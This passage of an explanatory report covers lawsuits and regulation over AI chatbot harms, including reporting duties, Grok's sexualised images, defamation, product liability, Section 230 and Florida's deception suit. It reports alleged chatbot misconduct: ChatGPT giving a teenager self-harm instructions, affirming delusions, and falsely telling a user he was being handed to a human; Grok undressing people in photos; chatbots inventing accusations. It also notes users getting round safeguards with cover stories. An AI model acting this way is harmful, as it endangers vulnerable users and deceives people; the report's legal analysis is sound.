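Confidentiality made *Tarasoff* a hard case for therapists, but it is a smaller obstacle for OpenAI. By August 2025, the company's published rules already allowed it to refer dangerous cases to the police. A legal duty would make such referrals mandatory.

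Besides drawing the therapist comparison, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence in ChatGPT's own behaviour and of aiding and abetting the shooter. A bystander usually has no duty to intervene, but someone whose own conduct makes an attack more likely is no longer just a bystander. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases in California, rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the chats sealed. In her order, she described ChatGPT's replies to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue", but she did not rule on whether the replies were to blame.

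Even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, the plaintiffs would have to show that the call would have made a difference. Police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health crises and about guns in her home, according to *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article from the Canadian research institute CIGI. Given that history, they might have taken a report of violent fantasies seriously. But they had not removed the danger despite what they already knew, so a call might not have changed the outcome.

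OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits moved to Canada because the police officers, doctors and school officials who could testify are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). A Canadian court would not have to follow *Tarasoff*, so the move could change which law applies. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported that the number of claims had grown to 37 when 30 more plaintiffs joined.

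### False alarms and private conversations

Suppose that 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that OpenAI identifies all of them but wrongly reports one in every 100,000 of the others. Police would receive about 9,000 reports on harmless people, ten for every correct report. These figures are invented, and a real system would miss some of the 900. Novelists, gamers and people frightened by the news also write about shootings.

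CIGI's article argues that a legal duty to report would make the problem worse, because a company that faces penalties only for silence will report whatever looks doubtful. The company usually has only the text of a chat, so the police would have to find out the rest. A person OpenAI bans by mistake can appeal and get the account back, but nobody can undo an armed police visit to someone's home, which can go badly if the person is in a mental health crisis.

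Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press in *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". 620 CKRM reported that she thought a legal threshold would probably not differ much from the one OpenAI said it already had. If so, a statute might not have changed the June 2025 decision. It could still change who is accountable for such a decision, because a regulator could ask to see the file and a company would risk more by ignoring its own staff.

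Companies do report child sexual abuse material in large numbers. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Federal law requires these reports, but the system works at this scale partly because possessing the material is itself a crime, so a reviewer can decide from the material alone. When a user writes about a shooting, the reviewer has to predict what the user will do.

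How much the duty would affect privacy depends on what triggers it. OpenAI already scans chats automatically, and its staff read some of the chats that the software flags. A duty that began only when a trained employee had concluded that a user was dangerous would require no additional scanning, but it would give companies a reason to hire fewer reviewers, who would reach fewer such conclusions. A duty to look for threats would remove that incentive but require companies to monitor everyone. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns that compulsory monitoring and reporting could conflict with Canadians' constitutional rights, and puts more weight on regulating how companies design chatbots.

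According to the legal clinic CIPPIC, Canada's AI minister and Altman discussed another option, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to notify the police. This would take the decision away from a company that may fear bad publicity or losing users. It would also let more strangers read private chats, most of them written by people who will never hurt anyone. The narrowest version would be limited to cases where the company's own staff disagree about calling the police. It would have covered Van Rootselaar and would affect few other users.

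### The Grok images of January 2026

When a user talks about violence, a chatbot company has to guess whether they will act on it. The company can block a request for a sexual image of a real person without predicting anyone's behaviour, because the image itself is harmful and the company's own system would be making it.

xAI built Grok into the social network X, which it also owned. In late December 2025 users began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes children, with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the result publicly, where the person in the photograph and everyone who knew them could see it.

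The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT's advice on self-harm, estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy also refers to millions of images and describes them as nonconsensual. The campaign group's estimate does not fully support that description, because the group did not look at users' prompts and so could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. Even if only a small fraction showed real people, the number of those images would still be very large.

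| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | xAI | Limits Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | Opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | X | Says it has blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, for paying users too |
| 14 and 16 January | California's attorney general | Opens an investigation, then demands that xAI stop producing the images |
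| 26 January | European Commission | Opens proceedings on whether X assessed and reduced the risks of using Grok |

Charging for the tool meant fewer people could use it and made them easier to trace, but it did not protect a woman whose harasser had a subscription. The British prime minister's office complained that xAI had made creating unlawful images a premium service. People could also still use Grok's separate app and website for free.

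The second restriction dealt with the images themselves, but it did not work reliably. In mid-January, Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 later that month. The tests were small and the reporters were trying to provoke failures, but the safeguard was poor if it still failed about two-thirds of the time after such publicity.

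Regulators responded faster than they had to most chatbot harms, partly because X is a social network and existing laws already covered it. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6%. The same laws cover standalone chatbots less well. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate whether the standalone Grok service had created illegal images, because of how Britain's Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation of X and xAI that month.

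Fortune's June summary of the European response (2026) mentioned investigations of Grok over sexualised material, including deepfake nudes. An investigation does not establish that a company broke the law. Even a large fine would come too late for the people in the pictures, since others could save and repost the images before anyone removed them.

### False statements about real people

Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements about real people. To win a defamation case in the United States, a person must generally show that someone communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about them to another person, and was at least careless about whether it was true. Public figures face a harder test: they must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. This is difficult to apply to software that has no beliefs in the ordinary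 sense, so in practice the dispute is about what the company knew.

Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, brought one of the first such cases against a chatbot company. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it produced a summary in which the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real suit had nothing to do with him. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. It held that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about its limits and he had the real document. The court also found that Walters had not shown the level of fault by OpenAI that the law required, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

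The journalist checked the claim and never published it. An employer who asked ChatGPT about a job applicant might not check the answer, and the applicant might never find out why they were rejected. OpenAI's general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes helped the company in court, but it would do little to protect that applicant.

A company is in a weaker position once someone has told it about a specific falsehood. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its chatbot had wrongly linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and that the false claims continued for months after he reported them. A Meta executive apologised publicly. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Because the case settled, no court ruled on how quickly a developer must correct a false statement after the person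 it concerns complains.

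## Lawsuits for injury: product liability and negligence

The families of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine sued over deaths, whereas Walters and Starbuck sued over their reputations. The families used law that courts developed for cars, medicines and machinery. This law varies among American states, and California's matters most to OpenAI, which is based there and faces dozens of injury suits in the state's courts.

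### What a claimant must prove

A negligence claim depends on how the company behaved. A family can win a strict product liability claim without showing that anyone was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect helped to cause the injury.

**Design defect.** Since 1978 California has had two tests, and a claimant needs to meet only one.

- *Consumer expectations.* Was the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way? Courts allow this test only where everyday experience tells people how safe the product should be. Jurors know that a parked car shouldn't catch fire, but they need engineers to tell them how its frame should bend in an unusual crash.
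- *Risk against benefit.* Do the dangers of the design outweigh its advantages? The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, a California manufacturer has to justify the design. Many other states instead require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative.

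In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant must show that the maker knew, or could have known from the science of the time, of a danger that ordinary users would not have recognised, and that the lack of a warning contributed to the injury. In the negligence version, the test is whether a reasonably careful company would have given a warning.

A **negligence** claim has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. A judge decides whether there was a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest. Duty can be a serious obstacle in suicide cases. In 1988 the California Supreme Court refused to hold a church liable for the suicide of a young man its pastors had counselled, because they were not therapists and had no duty to refer him to one. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's maker has no greater duty than a pastor. The families suing OpenAI would reply that their claims concern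 what ChatGPT did, as well as what it failed to do.

### The Raine complaint, claim by claim

Adam Raine's parents bring all of these claims. They also sue for wrongful death, seeking compensation for their own loss, and bring a survival action, which is the claim Adam could have brought if he had lived. The table pairs each of OpenAI's main points with the allegation it bears on most.

| Claim | What the parents allege | OpenAI's answer |
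|---|---|---|
| Design: consumer expectations | Nobody would expect a homework tool to become a teenager's confidant and then give him instructions for self-harm | Adam disguised his intentions to get round the safeguards |
| Design: risk against benefit | ChatGPT could end conversations about self-harm, as it did with requests for copyrighted material | It directed him to help more than 100 times |
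| Failure to warn | Nobody told the family that users could become dependent or that safeguards weaken in long chats | The terms told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts |
| Negligence | OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market over its safety team's objections, without age checks or parental controls | The terms required parental consent and barred users from seeking advice on self-harm |
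| Causation | The design and the missing warnings were a substantial factor in his death | He had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT |

The comparison with copyright is the parents' best evidence that a safer design was feasible, since OpenAI would only have had to extend something it already did. Edelson PC's complaint adds that OpenAI's software could detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. The software flagged 377 of Adam's messages, but only 23 with more than 90% confidence. An automatic shutdown at that level might have been enough, but a lower threshold would also have cut off many users who were in no danger.

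A jury would also have to weigh the risk of leaving a person in crisis alone. The parents might have a stronger case if they proposed a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests but keeps talking, which is close to what OpenAI says it now wants.

The complaint gives inconsistent dates for the end of ChatGPT's outright refusals. One passage says OpenAI replaced them in May 2024, four months before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly, and another says it removed them in February 2025. The parents attribute the rise in his use to the February change, but if refusals had already ended in May 2024, their absence can't by itself explain why his use rose so sharply the following year.

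OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the parents sued. California generally doesn't let claimants use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because allowing it would discourage companies from making improvements, but its Supreme Court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The parents could therefore try to use the new controls as evidence for their strict liability design claim but not for their negligence claim, even in the same trial.

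The parents' negligence claim relies on what people at OpenAI knew and decided. They allege that Altman overruled safety staff and cut months of testing, and they quote his remark that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". They also accuse the company of consciously disregarding users' safety. If they prove this, a jury could award punitive damages on top of compensation. The suit also names ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants.

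Other families have added their own legal theories. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message falsely saying it was handing him over to a human (McGuireWoods, 2025). That allegation fits the consumer-expectations test well because a juror needs no technical training to know what such a message should mean.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim for "negligent undertaking", which rests on the rule that someone who takes on protecting another person must do it with reasonable care. A company that scans messages for signs of suicide risk has arguably taken on that role. If courts accepted this argument broadly, a company might reduce its liability by scanning less, unless it also had a duty to scan.

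### "Not caused by ChatGPT"

OpenAI's main defence in the Raine case is that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The parents have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor, meaning more than a remote or trivial one, but not that it was the only cause. An existing illness doesn't defeat a claim, since a company that worsens a vulnerable person's condition is responsible for the additional harm.

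Suicide makes causation harder to prove because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own independent act, which breaks the chain between an earlier wrong and the death. A California appeal court recognised an exception in 1960 for a defendant who causes a mental illness that produces an uncontrollable impulse. Many courts also make exceptions where preventing suicide was part of the defendant's duty, as in a psychiatric hospital. The families' best reply is probably that OpenAI's software was checking for suicide risk. The company would therefore struggle to call the death unforeseeable, although a jury could still find that Adam would have died anyway.

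Causation is easier to prove when a chatbot answers a dangerous question and the user acts on the answer within hours, because the transcript shows much of the connection. A claim that months of flattery and companionship made someone ill is harder to prove, because it depends on expert opinion about how the person would have fared without them. Even a comparison of many users before and after a change to the model would not prove that the chatbot made any one of them ill.

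For the warning claim, the parents must also show that a warning would have changed someone's behavior. In the Setzer case, Judge Anne Conway accepted Megan Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off Character.AI if she had known the danger. Garcia did not have to show at that stage that she had a history of heeding warnings. At a trial, the company's lawyers could have challenged her statement by asking about the other apps on her son's phone.

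### Breaking the terms of service

In its filing, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

This defence combines an argument about contract with one about fault. The contract argument is weak. Minors can generally cancel their contracts under California law, and in her Florida case Garcia sought to cancel any agreement between her son and Character.AI. A manufacturer also can't normally use contract terms to avoid strict liability for injuring a consumer. And Adam's parents, who are suing partly for their own loss, never agreed to the terms of his contract.

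The argument about fault is stronger. A jury can reduce an award in proportion to the user's share of the blame, even in a strict liability case. But misuse completely excuses a manufacturer only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and it was the real cause of the injury. OpenAI could foresee that a teenager would discuss suicide with its chatbot, because it had written instructions for such conversations. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

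OpenAI also says Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions in order to bypass its warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The logs should show whether he needed elaborate stories, which would help OpenAI, or only a one-line excuse, which would help his parents argue that the safeguard was defective.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and older legal texts give examples such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the suits over the Florida State University shooting. According to Law360's summary, it says that ChatGPT can't be a product, "much less a defective one".

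Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. They have dismissed claims that *Dungeons & Dragons* or a violent video game led to a death. But software that does something other than convey ideas can count as a product. A Florida court allowed a product liability claim by a person who was hit by a Lyft driver and said the company's app had distracted the driver.

In May 2025 Judge Conway applied this distinction to Character.AI. She held that the app was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters behave like humans, all of which were design choices. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*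 treats the order as a rejection of the argument that software can't be a product because it isn't tangible.

An age check is clearly part of a product's design, but the model itself is much harder to classify. Training a chatbot to be agreeable is a design choice that takes effect through the chatbot's words. If the design claim covers that training, it may extend to almost everything the chatbot writes. A claim limited to features such as age checks and reporting buttons would leave out sycophancy, which the families see as a central defect.

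Families who failed to convince a court that an AI system is a product could still sue for negligence. They would have to prove that the company was careless, and they could not use the California rule that makes a manufacturer justify its design.

### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and a court order to pay damages counts as government action. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* explains that Character Technologies relied on decades of cases in which courts had dismissed claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led young people to suicide or murder. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote.

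Judge Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the model's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

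FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that she was wrong to doubt that a conversation in words is speech. They have a point, since people read a chatbot's replies as meaningful language and have some interest in being able to do so. However, the order left open whether chatbot output is protected.

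Even if a chatbot's output is speech, the company might still be liable for some of it. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court considered the conviction of a man who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the parts of a state law that banned advising or encouraging suicide, but upheld the ban on assisting it, which can include speech. A similar distinction for chatbots would protect much of what ChatGPT said to Adam about despair, but probably not detailed instructions. Claims about age checks or parental alerts would raise the fewest free-speech problems, because they don't ask a court to decide what a chatbot may say.

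### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people defamed in a Facebook post usually can't sue Facebook. OpenAI invokes Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, while the defendants in the Setzer case based their motions on free speech instead.

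OpenAI would have difficulty relying on Section 230 because no other person wrote ChatGPT's replies. The law doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, and OpenAI trained the model that wrote the replies. The company could argue that the model recombines what people have written and responds to what the user types, but a newspaper columnist also draws on other people's writing, and the column is still considered the columnist's own. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested, in a remark that isn't binding, that Section 230 might not cover material an AI generates.

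Section 230 could be more useful to a service such as Character.AI, where users write some characters' descriptions and opening lines. A company might escape liability for a cruel line that a user typed, but it would have a harder time blaming the user for replies its own model wrote in that character's voice.

### The Garcia order and the settlement

Most of Garcia's other claims also survived in May 2025. Judge Conway found that the defendants could owe a duty of care because they had released a product that created a foreseeable risk and could control that risk. She let a claim proceed that sexual conversations with Sewell broke a Florida law protecting children under 16. She dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, because their alleged conduct was directed at her son and she was not present to witness it.

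The order also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's design and supplied computing power, and the judge held that this could make Google liable as the maker of a component. Garcia also alleged that Google knew of the dangers from internal research, which was enough for a claim that it had knowingly assisted Character.AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was released from the suit. Garcia had 90 days to gather evidence about the court's authority over the two founders, after which they could renew their objection to being sued in Florida.

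The ruling decided only that the claims could go forward, assuming the facts were as Garcia described them. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would lead to more suits, and the Raines sued three months later. The post also warned that early victories might give plaintiffs false hope.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026. A settlement spares a family a trial about their child's illness, and any payment comes sooner. It also spares the companies a public examination of their records and the risk of an unfavourable precedent. No appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning, and other judges can disagree with it.

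### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026, the California courts grouped twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Shamblin family's suit and three others from Los Angeles, along with one that the family of 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey brought in San Francisco. Others came from Alameda and San Diego counties, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, and all of them concern GPT-4o.

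One San Francisco judge now manages pretrial preparation for the cases against OpenAI. The company's engineers can testify once instead of a dozen times, and the judge can decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, for all the cases at once. The court found that the cases had enough questions of law and fact in common to justify handling them together. It did not find that any of the claims were true, and each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

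The users' ages could matter a good deal. Of the eight cases in the original request for coordination, only the Raine and Lacey suits involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The other families can't rely on missing parental controls, so they have to argue that the product was unsafe for adults. OpenAI will probably respond that it was entitled to treat adults as capable of making their own choices.

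The group had grown to 19 suits when the court appointed Rachel Lanier as one of the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. By December it had grown to 33, with no reported verdict yet on whether ChatGPT had caused a user's death.

### Two suits over the Soelberg deaths

The estates of Suzanne Adams and of Stein-Erik Soelberg, the son who killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI separately in December 2025. First County Bank, the executor for Adams, sued in state court in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed of Stein-Erik's delusional thinking", Courthouse News reported. Soelberg's estate, represented by Emily Lyons, sued in federal court in the same city.

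In March OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss Lyons's suit or pause it while the state case proceeded. It argued that hearing two cases about the same events would waste the courts' time and resolve the dispute piecemeal, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026).

Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit on 13 April. Federal courts may defer to a similar state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, and he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state suit centres on whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and the federal suit on whether it contributed to Soelberg's suicide. The ruling addressed which court should hear the claims, not whether ChatGPT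 was defective or had caused either death.

The two estates must use the same chat logs to prove different things. Adams's estate has to address the fact that another person killed her and, because she never used ChatGPT, the limits on duties to third parties. Soelberg had a more direct relationship with OpenAI, but his estate will have to ask a jury for compensation even though he killed his mother. The two juries could also reach different conclusions about how ill he was and how ChatGPT affected him.

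### How the companies have conducted the cases

OpenAI first responded to the Raine suit by expressing sympathy and saying it was reviewing the filing, Arshad reported. Three months later, on the day it filed its answer, OpenAI published another statement of sympathy and said it was required to respond to the allegations. That is true, and a defendant who leaves out a defence at this stage may lose the right to use it later. But OpenAI's lawyers also chose to argue that a 16-year-old had broken its terms of service, which no rule required them to do.

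They also asked the family for a list of attendees at Adam's memorial service, and for photographs, videos and eulogies from it, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025. The family's lawyers called this harassment, and Futurism described the company's demands as "hair-raising". Some evidence about Adam's life is relevant, because his parents are seeking damages for the loss of their relationship with him and OpenAI says his death had other causes. His friends may know things that aren't in the chat logs. OpenAI's need for the eulogies is less clear, since its lawyers could have asked for the names of a few close friends and teachers.

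In December OpenAI said that it would seek only information relevant to the case, and that the family had chosen to keep only some of the chat transcripts sealed. OpenAI had originally sealed all of them, which protected Adam's privacy but also kept outsiders from checking its claim that the family had quoted selectively.

When the California suits were grouped, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment and noted that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more. Character.AI responded similarly after losing most of its motion in May 2025, stressing its recent safety updates and saying it looked forward to defending the case, Futurism reported. It agreed to settle less than eight months later. OpenAI could still settle too, but it faces far more claimants, and a generous settlement with one family would lead the others to expect more.

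### An airline answers for its chatbot

Most of the injury suits are against developers. The best-known ruling on a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference, and Moffatt produced a screenshot of the conversation.

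Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt won about C$812, including interest and fees.

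The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also much easier than a suicide case, because Moffatt relied on a single false statement and could show what it cost him. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply to a deployer that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The customer can sue the company whose website they used, and that company can try to recover the money from its supplier if their contract allows it. A California statute has since ruled out part of Air Canada's argument. Since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

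### The European Union's new rules

The EU has passed legislation that settles some of the questions American judges are answering case by case. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law, and the previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older products.

| Question | California and Florida cases | New EU directive |
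|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Courts are still deciding; Judge Conway said yes for design defects | Yes, including AI systems |
| Who proves the defect and its effect? | Mostly the claimant, though California can make the maker justify its design | The claimant, but courts must presume one or both in some cases |
| Does mental injury count? | Often, but the rules vary by claim | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
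| What about changes after release? | Claimants must tie the change to a defect or to carelessness | The maker remains liable for defects from updates it controls, and for missing safety updates |
| Can terms of service exclude liability? | Generally not for a consumer's injury | No |

The rules on proof could make the most difference. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, for example because the technology is complex. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

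Suppose a 19-year-old in Lyon develops psychosis after months of conversations with a chatbot released in 2027. Under the new rules, her lawyers could ask for the developer's internal tests of whether the model reinforces delusions. If the tests showed that the model often agreed with delusional users, and her doctors thought it had probably made her worse, a court might presume the causal link without requiring an expert to explain how the model produced each reply. In California her lawyers could also demand the tests, because American rules give claimants broad access to evidence, but they would still have to persuade a jury that the chatbot was a substantial factor in her illness.

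The directive's preamble, however, excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could therefore argue that its software worked properly and that only the information it provided was harmful, which would revive Judge Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas expressed in it. Courts can also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, so arguments about misuse will continue. The directive covers only compensation for actual losses, so a developer has less to fear from a single European claim than from an American jury that can award punitive damages, even if the European claim is easier to prove.

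## Safety claims treated as consumer deception

Families who sue over a death have to prove that the chatbot helped to cause it, while a state attorney general who sues for deception has to prove that the company made public statements about its product that were likely to mislead. A voluntary promise can therefore lead to a fine and a court order. At least eleven states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, and all of them accuse it of misleading people about safety.

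### From a promise to a penalty

A federal statute has banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices since 1938, and every state has its own version. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Florida's courts define a deceptive act as a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to their detriment. The state doesn't have to show that anyone at the company meant to lie.

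To collect a penalty, Florida must also show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The maximum is $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If 100,000 parents saw a misleading post, the limit would be $10,000 if the court counted the post as one violation, but $1 billion if it counted each parent.

A claim can also be deceptive if the company made it without evidence. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. Under the same rule, a regulator could ask which tests justified calling a chatbot safe, without first proving that the chatbot had injured anyone.

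The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company then violates it. In 2011 the commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. It issued an order in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. State attorneys general can often seek penalties for a first violation.

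The same statutes also ban unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. Under one test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Florida applies this test to ChatGPT's age checks and safety testing.

### Specific claims and vague praise

Courts call a seller's vague praise of its own product "puffery" and don't punish it, because they assume that no sensible buyer relies on it. A claim that someone could check, such as "our software checks every message for signs of self-harm," is riskier for the company than one that is hard to disprove, such as "we care about safety."

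The word "safe" can be either vague praise or a factual claim. In 2015 a federal judge in California let taxi companies pursue a complaint about Uber's phrase "safest ride on the road" because riders could take it as a measurable comparison with taxis. Consumers might likewise think that a chatbot company that calls its product safe for teenagers has tested it on the problems teenagers bring to it.

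Promises about the future are harder to challenge as deceptive than statements about the present. A company that sincerely plans to do something and later drops the plan has not necessarily misled anyone. It faces more legal risk if it never meant to carry out the plan or keeps advertising it after abandoning it. To challenge OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research, a state would need evidence of what the company intended in July 2023 or what it said afterwards.

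### Florida's complaint

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The 83-page complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, including the words "Built with safety in mind", according to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), and its first numbered paragraph reads only "Not so."

| Claim that Florida calls false | Florida's evidence | Could someone check the claim? |
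|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI gave its superalignment team 1% to 2% of its computing power, then dissolved the team | Hardly |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Adam Raine's death; tests by researchers posing as teenagers; alerts only for linked accounts | Partly |
| GPT-5 is a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Lawyers fined for citing cases that ChatGPT invented; bad tax advice | Partly, but it sounds like a boast |
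| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Yes, if OpenAI said it |
| ChatGPT has human characteristics, implied by its use of "I" and emotional language | It is software that imitates feeling | Yes, but users may not be fooled |

To support its claim about testing, Florida describes the rushed evaluation of GPT-4o in detail, but it quotes no advertisement in which OpenAI told consumers that its testing was adequate. Its closest support is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which few parents will have read.

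Much of Florida's evidence comes from journalism, especially a *New Yorker* article about Altman, and from other people's lawsuits. The state says it has personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads the rest "upon information and belief". That is normal at the start of a case, but Florida will need documents and witnesses to prove what OpenAI knew. Some of the strongest material comes from OpenAI itself, which wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might give advice on committing crimes, and later admitted that GPT-4o had been too flattering.

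Florida brings ten claims, four of them under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. One of the four uses the standard in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a service to get a parent's consent when it knows it is collecting data from a child under 13. The six other claims include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance, a doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. The state probably added these six partly because its trade-practices act excludes claims for personal injury or death.

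The state wants a court to permanently bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. It also wants penalties, damages, and an order barring the company from collecting data from children under 13 without notice and parental consent.

Florida's case against OpenAI spent the summer in federal court. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) reported that the state wanted it returned to Highlands County, where it had been filed. Florida had anticipated a move to federal court and stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

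*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that on 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. The request goes well beyond addressing deception, because if advertising misled parents, the obvious remedy is to correct the advertising.

### "Safe by default"

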